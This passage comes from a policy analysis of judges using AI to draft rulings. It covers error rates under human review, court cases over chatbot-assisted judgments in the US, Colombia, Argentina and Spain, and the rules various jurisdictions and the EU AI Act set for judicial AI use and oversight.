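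final error = *t*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *t*)*o*

With these numbers, the reviewer misses an error in 0.06 × 0.4, or 2.4 percent, of cases and wrongly overturns a correct answer in 0.94 × 0.02, or about 1.9 percent. The total error rate is about 4.3 percent, less than half the reviewer's error rate when working alone.

In 10,000 answers, the number of errors falls from 1,000 to 428, but 240 of the 428, or 56 percent, come from the tool. If a reviewer working alone would have made mistakes on those 240 questions at the usual rate of 10 percent, they would have answered 216 correctly. Debtors as a group are better off with the tool, even though it causes those 216 errors. In practice the number would probably be lower than 216, since questions the tool gets wrong are often hard for people too.

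The tool may also repeat the same error across cases, whereas a tired reviewer misreads one statement and gets the next one right. If the tool misreads the way a particular bank sets out its statements, it may make the same mistake in every case involving that bank, and the same debt buyer may gain each time. But a repeated error is easier to find and correct once someone notices it.

The total error rate reveals surprisingly little about how well the reviewer is checking. The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer catches:

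| Tool errors caught | Final error rate | Share of remaining errors that come from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9% | 76% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 69% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 56% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 24% |

Even a reviewer who catches none of the tool's errors has a lower error rate with the tool than the 10 percent they had alone. A court could therefore report better accuracy after introducing the tool even if its staff had stopped checking altogether. In this example, a reviewer who catches less than about 31 percent of the tool's errors also does worse than the tool alone. To know whether human review works, a court has to measure *c* directly, for instance by having experts recheck a random sample of approved cases.

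### Why the result does not carry over to contested motions

These calculations depend on knowing which answers are wrong. For a default judgment, three trained students can agree on whether a file contains a bank statement with a payment date. A contested motion often has no agreed answer. Eric Alston and William Lehr, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), describe cases in which even settled facts do not determine whether a party is liable. The garage's message about the car's "history" raises such a question. Without an agreed answer, nobody can calculate the tool's error rate or tell whether a judge who changed the draft improved it or made it worse.

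The Default Assistant also works from a list that lawyers wrote from the statute, so it checks for defects that no party has raised. A tool that drafts a ruling relies heavily on the briefs to work out which issues matter. When Ho and Martin had a model prepare questions for an appeal court, it gave each issue about as much attention as the briefs did, whereas judges often use a hearing to probe what the parties avoided. If the buyer's lawyer spends two lines on the message and ten pages on the expert report, the draft may have the same imbalance.

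Checking a draft is harder as well. The judge can follow a link to confirm that the mechanic said what the draft quotes, but has to read the rest of the testimony to confirm that nothing else in it contradicts him, which is the work that the tool was supposed to save. Ho and Martin found this problem in a memo that an AI agent wrote on objections to a change in environmental rules. In 18 minutes, the agent searched a collection of 88,800 public comments and produced a well-organised memo with accurate citations. They had to inspect its search process to discover that it had retrieved just the top ten results of each search, because checking the citations would not have revealed this.

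Disagreeing with a draft ruling also takes more effort than disagreeing with the Default Assistant. A judge who rejects a draft has to rewrite it, whereas a reviewer can overrule the Default Assistant on one question by choosing the other answer, and the remaining six recommendations stand.

Some parts of a contested motion do resemble the default checks. In California, a party that asks for summary judgment must file a numbered list of the facts it considers undisputed, citing evidence for each, and the opponent must respond to each item. A tool could check whether page 14 of the mechanic's testimony supports item 9, and the judge could confirm the answer by reading that page. Researchers could test such a tool the same way as the Default Assistant. The judge would still have to decide whether a reasonable jury could find from the garage's message that it hid the accident, which can't be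 looked up in the file.

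## Judgments challenged because a judge used a chatbot

The courts in Los Angeles and Pakistan chose a tool and knew which judges had it. Elsewhere, judges have used ordinary chatbots on their own initiative, and higher courts or disciplinary bodies have then had to determine whether those judges decided the cases themselves.

A chatbot can cause three defects in a judgment: citations to sources that do not exist, reasons that are not the judge's, and an outcome that is not the judge's. In the used-car dispute, an invented precedent on concealment would be the first defect. The second would occur if the judge thought the mechanic was mistaken but the judgment described him as evasive, and the third if the garage won because the chatbot proposed it. The invented precedent is easy to detect, but whether the other two defects are present depends on what the judge thought and when.

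### Invented authorities in two US federal courts

Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, the two federal judges whose 2025 rulings contained invented citations, explained the errors in letters to Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Grassley published the letters in October 2025.

Neals withdrew his opinion refusing to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. He wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against chambers and law school policy, and that the draft went out before the usual review.

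Judge Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. He replaced the order and at first described the mistakes as clerical. He later wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft, and that the draft had entered the court's records before the normal checks. The corrected order still blocked the law.

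Both judges withdrew their rulings, which removed the false citations, so no appeal court had to ask whether either judge had decided the case himself. Their explanations still raise that question, because both admitted that reasons had gone out in their names before the review that should have checked them. Wingate's result did not change, but that could be because he decided first and left the writing to his clerk, or because he started from the draft and later corrected its details. A Quebec judgment of 2026 also cited invented cases.

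### A Colombian judge who printed the chatbot's answers

In Colombia, a mother asked the courts to order a health insurer to stop charging fees for her autistic son's treatment and to pay for his transport. She won in December 2022. The appeal judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, upheld that decision on 30 January 2023 and copied ChatGPT's answers to his questions into the judgment. One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from paying for therapies, which he also had to decide.

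Padilla himself announced in the judgment that he was consulting ChatGPT, and he later talked about it on the radio. La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* quotes him as saying that such tools should make drafting easier but are not meant to replace the judge.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). It questioned whether a judge or an AI had made the decision, and whether the reasons were sound or a product of hallucination and bias. If an AI had made the decision, Padilla's judgment would have violated due process, which includes the right to a "natural judge", a judge appointed by law before the case arose.

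The court found no violation because Padilla had used ChatGPT after reasoning through the case and deciding it. It inferred this from the order of his judgment. He first stated the position he would defend, then set out the constitutional provisions and a precedent with matching facts. He applied them to the boy's case, concluded that the fees were a barrier to treatment, and only then announced his questions to ChatGPT. The court also found that he had entered no personal data but had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility.

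The order of a judgment is weak evidence of the order in which the judge thought. Padilla could have asked ChatGPT first and then arranged the judgment in the usual way, and a language model asked to write a judgment would also put the rules before the result. The court's conclusion is more convincing because an earlier judge had already ruled for the boy, and because a judge who wanted to hide that a machine had decided the case would probably not have printed its answers.

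The court upheld most of Padilla's judgment and extended the transport order. It also told the body that administers Colombia's courts to circulate the ruling to every court. That body, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), did so and included a short guide.

### A chatbot's reply in an Argentine conviction

The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, an appeal court in Argentine Patagonia, reached the opposite result in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025). A judge sitting alone had convicted a man of breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The case relied heavily on footage from nearby security cameras. A police officer said he recognised the man in the footage, and a forensic expert compared the images with photographs of the man and his car.

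The defence argued that both pieces of evidence were invalid. It had seen no records of how the police obtained the footage, and the expert's report was dated later than the day announced for the examination. The judge rejected these arguments in point IV of his judgment. Just above the heading for point IV, the appeal judges found the line "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

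The three appeal judges raised the issue of AI themselves; the defence had not complained about it. They unanimously annulled the conviction on 15 October 2025, but gave somewhat different reasons.

Carina Estefanía thought the judge had probably delegated the decision. He had signed a text with the chatbot's reply still in it, so he could not have checked it properly. He had also left in the names of the people involved and had not disclosed his use of AI. She noticed that point IV ended by calling the evidence valid for an assessment he "developed in the following pages", as if he had weighed the evidence before deciding whether he could use it. But a chatbot had re-edited that paragraph, so the odd order may come from the chatbot's wording rather than the judge's reasoning.

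Martín Zacchino began by noting that the province allows judges to use generative AI. He wrote that the leftover line alone was not enough to annul the judgment. He was persuaded because nobody could tell whether the judge had used the chatbot to tidy his own text or to devise the legal solution. The judgment had no citations, so readers could not check its sources. Zacchino also considered whether a human assistant had written the line, but the judge had none, and the neutral Spanish was typical of a chatbot.

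Hernán Dal Verme held that a court cannot convict someone on reasons of unknown origin. He asked whether the chatbot had information about the defendant's earlier convictions for property crimes, and whether this had biased its answer on the evidence. The judge had announced the guilty verdict aloud at the end of the trial, with the written reasons to follow. Dal Verme checked the record of that announcement for the judge's reasoning, but found only a statement that the judge considered the two pieces of evidence valid, and no explanation of why.

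The judge orally announced both the conviction and his conclusion on the evidence before he issued the written judgment. This makes it less likely that the chatbot's text determined the outcome, though he could have consulted it earlier. The word "re-edited" implies an earlier version, which he may have written himself or obtained from the chatbot. The doubt is therefore mostly about the reasons rather than the verdict, and the appeal judges treated the lack of any record as a failure to give reasons. The three opinions do not mention anyone asking the judge for his chat history or an explanation.

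Estefanía wrote that she had found no earlier case of a judge using such an assistant to develop the grounds of a decision, but Colombia's Constitutional Court had decided such a case fourteen months earlier. The Colombian court's test might not have settled the Esquel case, because Padilla, the judge in the Colombian case, had printed the chatbot's answers separately, while the Esquel judge's text was mixed with the chatbot's.

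### The province's highest court restores the conviction

The prosecutors appealed, and in March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge has stated, not the secret deliberation behind them. In the court's view, that deliberation includes forming a conviction, reading precedents, talking to academics and using support tools. It said a judge does not have to account for the materials he used or discarded, because having to do so would threaten his independence.

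They also held that a court may annul a judgment only if an irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm, and that being unable to reconstruct how the judge wrote the text is not enough. The province's rules on AI, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), had been in place for two months when the trial judge issued his judgment. The rules bind judges as a duty of office, but breaking them does not automatically make a judgment void. The appeal judges should have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who gave the verdict. A new panel must decide the defence's original complaints.

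The Colombian and Argentine cases therefore no longer have opposite results, but the two high courts reasoned differently. The Colombian court asked when the judge had used the chatbot and was satisfied by the evidence it found. The Argentine court held that appeal judges should not look into that question. It still requires "real, critical" human control before the judgment, but an appeal court that may look only at the finished text cannot tell whether the judge exercised that control.

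Comparing AI with books and conversations makes the ruling easier to accept than it should be. A judge who reads a textbook on security footage learns a general rule but still has to apply it to the case. A chatbot can also apply the rule and write the passage in which the judge claims to have applied it. A clerk's draft is a better comparison, and appeal courts do not usually investigate those either.

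Reviewing only the stated reasons can still reveal some of the harm. Zacchino noted that point IV described the footage as "reproduced", although the prosecution had never played it at the trial. The defence had complained that the judge never saw the footage, so the new panel can consider this mistake whether it came from the judge or the chatbot. The highest court did not discuss the mistake. If a passage misstated nothing, the panel would have no such mistake to consider, even if the judge had never thought about what the passage said.

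### A Spanish panel that had already deliberated

According to El Español's *El primer expediente a un juez por usar IA en una sentencia* (2026), a panel of judges in Spain had deliberated on a civil appeal, and one of them was responsible for writing the judgment. When he submitted it for signature, the others found some of his messages to ChatGPT in the text. They reported him to the president of their court, who passed the matter to the council that governs Spain's judges.

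In the messages, ChatGPT wrote that the court had refused a piece of evidence. The judge asked which evidence it meant and where it had got this from. Later he asked for a result that was "a bit longer". His questions about the evidence can support either side. He may have been checking a claim he suspected was false, as careful use requires, or he may not have known from the file whether the court had refused any evidence.

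The official who brings disciplinary cases against judges proposed a 15-day suspension for inexcusable ignorance of judicial duties and a fine for revealing case information. El País' *El Poder Judicial sanciona a un juez por usar Chat GPT* (2026) puts the proposed fine at 501 euros, while El Español reports 1,000. The official objected to the judge giving colleagues an "apparent judgment" whose reasons came from ChatGPT's analysis of the file, but not to the use of AI as such. The public prosecutor's office saw no disciplinary offence and asked the council to close the case.

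On 27 April 2026 the council's disciplinary commission fined the judge 1,000 euros for revealing case information and rejected the suspension. It found by six votes to one that he had used AI "as an aid and complement, but not in place of his judicial functions". The majority did not find it proven that he had written the judgment with AI, and took into account that the panel had already deliberated on the legal grounds and the outcome.

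This is better evidence than the order of paragraphs, because the other panel members knew what they had agreed and could object if the draft included a ground that nobody had discussed. A judge sitting alone, as in Esquel, has no colleagues who can check the draft this way.

The panel's deliberation does not fully rebut the charge. A panel may agree that a contract was invalid because the seller concealed a defect, but leave one member to work out which messages prove the concealment. If that member has a chatbot do this, the chatbot supplies some of the reasons for the outcome the panel chose. The official treated writing the reasons as part of judging, while the majority gave more weight to who had decided the case.

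The commission punished the judge for what it could prove. His messages helped to show that he had uploaded a case file, but it is much harder to establish whether he let the chatbot reason for him. The council had issued an instruction on AI in January 2026, but the fine rests on an older provision about revealing case information, which he could also have broken by sending the file to a friend.

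### A conviction drafted before the closing arguments

The date of a draft judgment can be evidence that a judge decided the outcome before hearing the whole case. In a Colombian trial for sexual offences against a child, the defence found a draft in the court's digital file before the lawyers had made their closing arguments. The draft assessed the evidence and sentenced the defendant to 18 years in prison. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the text showed signs of AI. Colombia's Supreme Court overturned the decision of a court in Cali and protected the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial.

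A conviction drafted this early would raise the suspicion that the judge had decided without hearing the defence, even if a clerk had written it. Some courts prepare drafts early and change them later, so an early draft does not prove that the judge's mind was closed. But it gives the defendant something concrete to object to, which the defendant in Esquel lacked. Decision-first use, where the judge decides and then asks a chatbot for reasons, also protects judicial conviction only if the judge hears the closing arguments before deciding.

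### What a leftover line can prove

The judge in Esquel would probably have avoided any challenge over AI if he had deleted one line. Estefanía wrote that the appeal judges would never have discovered the judge's use of AI without that line. The Spanish judge's colleagues noticed that he had used AI because he had left his messages in the draft.

Such cases cannot show how common chatbot use is among judges, because nobody knows what share of judgments written with a chatbot contain a visible trace of it. Ten discoveries would fit 1,000 such judgments if one in a hundred contains a trace, or 10,000 if one in a thousand does. A trace is also better evidence of poor proofreading than of deference to the chatbot. A judge who decided the case alone and asked only for better grammar may forget to delete the chatbot's reply, while one who adopted the chatbot's outcome and then edited the text carefully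 leaves no trace.

A leftover line is therefore some evidence of delegation, but not much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 judges let a chatbot decide a point and 900 only have it edit their text. If 3 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second leave a line behind, three of the twelve judges who do so will have delegated, or one in four.

A one-in-four chance that a judge gave up his duties is far too low to justify disciplining him, but a defendant could fairly object to going to prison on those odds. So, on similar evidence, the Spanish commission could reasonably refuse to suspend a judge and the Esquel appeal judges could reasonably worry about a conviction. The main disagreement in Argentina was about who should bear the consequences of that doubt.

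### Presumption, disclosure or a shifted burden

Courts could deal with that doubt in three ways. They could presume that the judge decided, require judges to disclose their use of AI, or make the judge or the state show that the reasoning was the judge's own once someone has proved that AI was used. The rules would treat the cases differently:

| Rule | Padilla's judgment | Esquel conviction | AI draft without a trace |
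|---|---|---|---|
| Presume the judge decided | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Require disclosure | Discloses the answers, but not everything the court wanted | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule, but nobody notices |
| Shift the burden once use is shown | Probably stands | Needs an explanation or a new decision | Never comes up |

Chubut's highest court chose the presumption, which protects the secrecy of deliberation and treats AI like other help that judges receive. The presumption also avoids retrials, which burden defendants, victims and witnesses who did nothing wrong. Prosecutors could not have used the new trial ordered by the Esquel appeal judges to show the footage they had omitted the first time.

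A defendant can hardly ever rebut the presumption, because the evidence of delegation is in the judge's chat history, which the defendant cannot see. The court also requires proof of harm before it will annul a judgment. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs an AI-written judgment or the program's creator is responsible for its errors. The Argentine answer is the judge, but holding the judge responsible does not establish who made the decision, so the defendant's problem remains.

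Disclosure would let the parties object while the case is still open. They would learn little from a statement that the judge used AI, because that could mean either a grammar check or a proposed verdict. The Esquel appeal judges wanted to know which tool the judge had used, what data he had given it and what he had asked it to do. It would be just as useful to know when he used it.

But disclosure relies on judges being honest, and it can penalise those who are. Padilla published his questions and the chatbot's answers, and had to wait until August 2024 to learn whether his judgment was valid. A judge who had deleted them might never have faced a review. If courts annul judgments because of a disclosure, judges will have good reason not to disclose. Lawyers may also trust a judgment less when the judge discloses using a chatbot, as the Czech labelling experiment suggests.

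Shifting the burden would put the duty to explain on the person who has the information. It would not have to lead to a retrial, because an appeal court could decide the affected point again from the file. Zacchino and Dal Verme rejected that solution for the Esquel case because the defendant would get his first valid answer from the appeal court and lose his legal right to a full review of that answer. Shifting the burden would conflict with the secrecy of deliberation if judges had to give their chats to the parties. Another judge could read the chats in private instead, but someone would still have to keep them.

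The rule would apply only to judges whose chatbot use had come to light, so it would not address drafts that showed no sign of it. It could still change how judges work. A judge who had written down the outcome and main grounds before opening the chatbot could produce a dated note as evidence. Without such a note, even a judge who had done all the thinking alone might have little evidence except the judgment itself.

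## What court rules allow judges to delegate and which safeguards they require

A judge accused of letting a chatbot decide has an easier defence if a rule fixed beforehand what judges may delegate. Courts and legislators have written many such rules in the past few years. Nearly all of them leave the decision to the judge, but they differ on whether a machine may draft the reasons:

| Rule | May a machine draft the reasons? | What the judge must do |
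|---|---|---|
| Quebec, guidelines of 2026 | No | Write the reasons, then use AI at most to polish them |
| Morocco, circular of November 2026 | Not the assessment of facts or responsibility | Form a conviction without relying on AI output |
| England and Wales, statement of October 2026 | Only without displacing the judge's reasoning | Review, verify and approve every output |
| Spain, instruction of 2026 and decree-law of 2023 | Yes, as a draft | Keep effective control and validate the final text |
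| Brazil, resolution of 2025 | Yes, on the judge's instructions | Supervise the text and settle the final version |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, usually with the safeguards for high-risk tools | Oversee the tool and be able to override it |

### Bans on drafting the reasons

Quebec's courts let judges use AI to polish text they have written themselves. According to CFJC Today, judges may not use it to do legal reasoning, analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome, or draft the parts of a decision that do any of these things. In the used-car case, the judge could ask a chatbot to shorten a paragraph on why the mechanic was not believable, but only after writing the paragraph.

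The guidelines cover any use that has the "effect or purpose" of determining the outcome or formulating the reasons. A judge knows the purpose of a request but cannot easily tell whether the response influenced the decision. For example, a judge who asks only for a timeline of the messages may form a view of the case that depends on which messages the tool listed. Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reports a related criticism by lawyer Dmitry Shniger that the guidelines list prohibitions without telling judges how to use the technology properly.

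In a circular of 30 November 2026, Morocco's judicial council barred judges from using AI output to form their conviction or to assess facts and responsibility, according to Le360's *Le Conseil supérieur du pouvoir judiciaire encadre l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Judges may use AI for preparatory, research and technical tasks. These permitted uses are hard to separate from the prohibited ones, because a judge who finds a persuasive precedent with AI has used its output in forming a view. The circular partly resolves this by requiring judges to check laws and precedents in official sources, so that they rely on the precedent itself rather than the tool's account of it. A summary of what a witness said, however, can be checked only against the record.

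India may restrict AI by subject. Draft regulations from a committee of its Supreme Court would let courts use AI for scheduling, transcription and translation, but not to assess witness credibility, the risk of flight or reoffending, or eligibility for bail, as Chief Justice Surya Kant explained in Business Standard's *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience*. The ban would cover both the American risk scores and an AI-written finding on the mechanic.

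### Supervised drafting in Spain and Brazil

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary issued Instruction 2/2026 on 28 January 2026. It allows judges to use AI only as a support tool under "real, conscious, and effective human control" (translated in apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*). AI may not make judicial decisions, evaluate facts or evidence, or interpret and apply the law on its own. Judges may use only tools that the council or the justice administrations have provided or cleared, according to The Portugal Post (2026).

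A draft of the reasons necessarily evaluates facts and applies law, so whether a judge may use one depends on the words "on its own". A Spanish decree-law of December 2023 is clearer. It allows the courts' computer systems to generate all or part of a draft, which may serve as the basis for a ruling. The system may generate the draft only when the user asks, the user must be free to change all of it, and it becomes a ruling only when the judge validates the final text. Because the judge has to ask, no Spanish judge should open a file and find a proposed outcome already there. But these conditions do not require the judge to have reached a view before asking.

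Spanish judges have noticed this gap. *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026), a bulletin of the association Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia, discusses how far AI can assist a judge. Montalbán Losada wants judges to keep the intellectual authorship of the decision, and warns that assistance can turn into delegation without the judge intending it. Piñeiro Vilas proposes adding "cognitive independence", meaning a judge's effective capacity to form their own view, to the classical idea of judicial independence. The classical guarantees protect judges mainly from ministers, parties and superiors who want a particular result. They do not cover the influence a draft can have when nobody wanted a particular result.

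Brazil's National Council of Justice comes closest to requiring judges to decide a case before using AI to draft the ruling. Its Resolution 615 of March 2025 sorts AI uses by risk. Producing supporting text for a judicial act is low-risk if the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions on which the text is based, especially the decisions on preliminary issues and on the merits. Weighing evidence in contested cases and concluding how the law applies to particular facts are high-risk. Courts must monitor and audit these uses more closely. The same software can therefore fall into either class, since its draft is low-risk if the judge tells it that a car buyer wins because the garage concealed an accident, but high-risk if the judge uploads the file and asks who should win.

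Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses an AI drafting tool called MARIA, which it introduced in December 2024. MARIA drafts the headnote, a summary of the judgment, from the judge's finished opinion. It also drafts the report that recounts the history of an appeal. For one type of complaint filed directly with the court, it reads the initial petition and answers a set of standard questions about it. The last two tasks come before the judge has decided, but neither involves recommending which side should win.

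AI use among Brazilian judges extends far beyond this one court's tool. Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reports that 84 percent of the 1,041 judges in a CNJ survey used AI at work, up from 13.3 percent in 2024. Of the users, 67.3 percent drafted documents with it, or about 57 percent of all judges surveyed. The users' most common tools were Gemini and ChatGPT, although the resolution directs courts to prefer public systems. The CNJ had considered banning private systems but dropped the idea when judges objected.

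The caseload behind these figures is heavy, with 83 million pending cases for about 19,000 judges, or nearly 4,400 each. *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026) reports that Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, said he moved to a civil court only because he was willing to work with AI, given the volume and repetition there. He said that he and his staff check everything, and 97.1 percent of judges in the CNJ survey said the same about their own practice. Veja's figures do not distinguish judges who gave the tool an outcome from judges who asked it for one, so they do not show how many kept to the low-risk kind of drafting.

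Some rules on court documents focus on a different danger, the exposure of the parties' data. Italy's judicial council is open to judges using Microsoft's Copilot on judicial documents if they anonymise them, and it relied on the supplier's assurances about where the data stay, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Anonymising a file protects the parties' privacy but does not affect whether the draft changes the judge's mind. A framework in the Philippines, described in The Daily Tribune (2026), permits judges to use AI for research and summaries when preparing court documents.

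### How the EU AI Act classifies court tools

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI tools and the organisations that supply or use them. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk.

Diário de Notícias' *Inteligência logarítmica nos Tribunais* explains that a system is in principle high-risk if its purpose is to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a specific case. A tool that drafts a ruling from the case file does all of these things. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not high-risk even when a court uses them.

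A tool on the high-risk list can still qualify for an exception if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act names four situations in which this may be so:

- The tool performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a human has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
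- It performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals cannot use the exception. A provider who relies on it has to document the reasons before selling the tool.

The first step is harder to apply to a general chatbot because its maker did not intend it for courts. A court that adopts one for drafting rulings changes the chatbot's purpose and may take on the provider's duties. The Act applies much less easily to a judge who uses ChatGPT privately than to a court that buys a drafting tool.

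For high-risk tools, the provider must make human oversight possible. The person overseeing the tool must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act explicitly mentions. The court must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require the court to measure how many wrong drafts its judges catch. Awareness of bias may not be enough to protect them, since warning participants about bias in experiments with opinionated writing assistants did not reduce its effect on them.

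The duties for high-risk AI systems do not bind courts yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the Council of Europe, courts will then also have to assess a tool's impact on fundamental rights, though it says only that systems used in the justice system "could potentially belong" to the high-risk group.

### Whether a drafting tool is preparatory

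The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory tasks. These are more modest than drafting a decision, although a draft is also preparatory in the everyday sense. The preamble's example of improving a completed human activity is polishing the language of a text already written. Birss's practice of uploading a finished judgment to find unclear passages fits this example well.

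A draft-first tool does not fit either. When Learned Hand proposes denying the garage's motion for summary judgment, it interprets the messages and applies the law to them, and the judge reads the result before ruling. A provider could call this work preparatory only if it showed that the proposal does not materially influence the outcome. No published trial supports that claim, and the anchoring experiments make it implausible when the draft contains a sum of money or a criminal sentence.

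Decision-first drafting is harder to classify, but the safer reading is that a tool which writes the reasons is high-risk even when the judge supplies the outcome. The judge has completed the decision but not the reasons, and writing the reasons applies the law to the facts, which is the purpose the Act lists. A provider could argue that the tool merely improves a completed activity and cannot influence an outcome the judge has already decided. But a judge who wrote the reasons personally might have found a gap in the reasoning that would have reversed the result.

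A tool can also affect who wins a case even when it appears to perform only a narrow procedural task. Frauke, the Frankfurt court's system for flight claims, extracts the length of a flight's delay from the pleadings, and a difference of a few minutes can decide the case. Whether such a tool qualifies for the exception should depend on whether the judge checks that number against the pleadings, which the provider cannot guarantee when it documents its assessment.

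### Opinion No. 29 and the Norwegian debate

The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe's governments, has prepared its own standard, Opinion No. 29. A working group met in April and June 2026 to draft it, and the CCJE (2026) scheduled its adoption for a plenary meeting on 23–25 November.

*Ce se întâmplă dacă judecătorul îți soluționează dosarul cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale* (Pușcaș, 2026), published on 30 November, reports new Council of Europe standards for judges' use of AI. The article does not identify them as Opinion No. 29, but the subject and date make it very likely that they are, and that the opinion was adopted on schedule. The standards sort judicial uses of AI into three categories and treat drafting judgments and their reasons as high-risk. AI may not replace the judge, even implicitly. Only the judicial authority should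 authorise tools, and judges must be free to refuse them.

These standards call drafting high-risk but do not forbid it, so they are closer to the EU's approach than to Quebec's. The freedom to refuse AI may matter more than it seems, because if a court comes to expect the output that AI makes possible, a judge who writes the reasons personally will fall behind colleagues and need some protection to keep doing so. The opinion advises governments and courts but does not bind them. The Council of Europe has separate guidelines on generative AI for courts, which guarantee access to a human judge and reserve judicial power to the courts.

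Norway's national courts administration circulated a draft guide that would let judges use AI to draft summaries of the facts, proofread, improve language, check for consistency and create templates for current cases from earlier ones. *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* (Gräsberg, 2026) reports that the Norwegian bar association responded in October 2026 that this was too loose. The association warned of automation bias and wrote that a well-written, seemingly balanced draft could set the premises for the rest of the analysis, even if the judge meant to use AI only as a tool.

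The bar wants to exclude AI from weighing evidence, applying the law and giving reasons. It might accept help with language, structure and proofreading after the judge has finished the text. It also wants mandatory controls and a way to trace how judges used the tool.

The courts administration and the bar disagree most over the factual summary. The administration considers it a routine part of the judgment, and British judges who find setting out settled facts tedious would agree. The bar's warning is more convincing where the facts are in dispute, because a summary that begins with the garage's account of the sale gives the judge a starting point that the buyer must then persuade the judge to abandon. No experiment has tested this with judges. The American law students who read one-sentence AI summaries did not change their view of who should win, but they also had the whole complaint.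 A rule could allow AI to summarise only facts that both parties accept.

### Whether review and a signature are enough

Most of these rules depend on a human reviewing and signing the text. The position statement for England and Wales requires judges to review, verify and approve every AI output they use in judicial work. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI there, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He gave it a task to which he already knew the answer, so that he could tell whether its response was acceptable. His condition is stricter than the rule, which lets a judge approve a text without knowing the answer.

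Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, criticized this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they do not reliably tell good advice from bad. Requiring oversight that does not work therefore makes a faulty tool look acceptable, and the official who signs takes the blame for errors that the vendor and the agency introduced. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and obtain public approval before adopting it.

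AI drafts are open to both objections. The calculation for debt claims showed that a court's accuracy can improve even if its reviewers catch none of the tool's errors, so good results do not prove that anyone is checking. Careful review also uses up the time the draft was supposed to save. Suppose a draft saves the judge an hour of writing and contains 40 factual sentences. If checking each sentence against the file takes one minute, the judge saves only 20 minutes. If it takes two, writing the draft personally would have been faster. A court that schedules its work as if each draft saves the full hour leaves judges no time to check.

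Defenders of oversight can answer that Green's first flaw does not always apply. Law students caught many of the Default Assistant's mistakes, and judges in the bail trials often rejected the score's recommendation. People can oversee a tool when they can easily check its answers and are free to disagree. The opinion column in Diário de Notícias calls for similar conditions, namely time, information and authority. Besides catching errors, the signature identifies who is responsible for the judgment and gives the losing party reasons to appeal against.

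This reply works better for a payment date than for a finding about the mechanic's honesty, which no link can confirm. It also doesn't address the second flaw Green identifies, since a signature looks the same whether or not the judge checked anything. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable even to someone who thinks judges are better overseers than most officials. But meeting that demand means delay for people waiting for rulings, and a strict ban can lead to hidden use through private accounts that no court has tested. A limited trial that produces the evidence is a possible compromise, but only if the court includes safeguards that measure something.

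### Safeguards for the judge's first view

To avoid anchoring on the tool's proposed result, a judge could record the outcome and main grounds before seeing its draft. This takes a few minutes in a simple case, but it carries the two risks Dominguez Braswell conceded, which are hardening a first instinct and storing private deliberations. Brazil's resolution calls for instructions on the merits, but no court appears to require a locked record before the judge sees a draft.

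Such records would also provide data on how often judges switch to the draft's result. If judges recorded their initial views in 200 cases, disagreed with the draft in 40, and adopted its result in ten of those, they would have switched in a quarter of disagreements. Some would have changed their minds anyway on rereading the file, so this figure would be an upper estimate of the draft's influence, provided judges recorded their views honestly.

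If the judge has no view yet, the tool could write two drafts, one for each party. This is meant to address the one-sided selection of facts that Rodriguez got from his second prompt. It is also meant to address the effect of presenting one side first, which changed the winner in many of Suttle and Lillis's trials, so the court should show the drafts in random order. The judge would have twice as much to read, and a model can write an equally fluent draft for a hopeless position, which may make an easy case look close. No court appears to have tried this for rulings.

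Two drafts could also create a new anchor in cases about money. If one awards 3,000 euros and the other 15,000, a judge may lean towards 9,000 because it lies in the middle. Leaving the sum blank in both drafts avoids this, and would also help when there is only one draft.

### Records and disclosure

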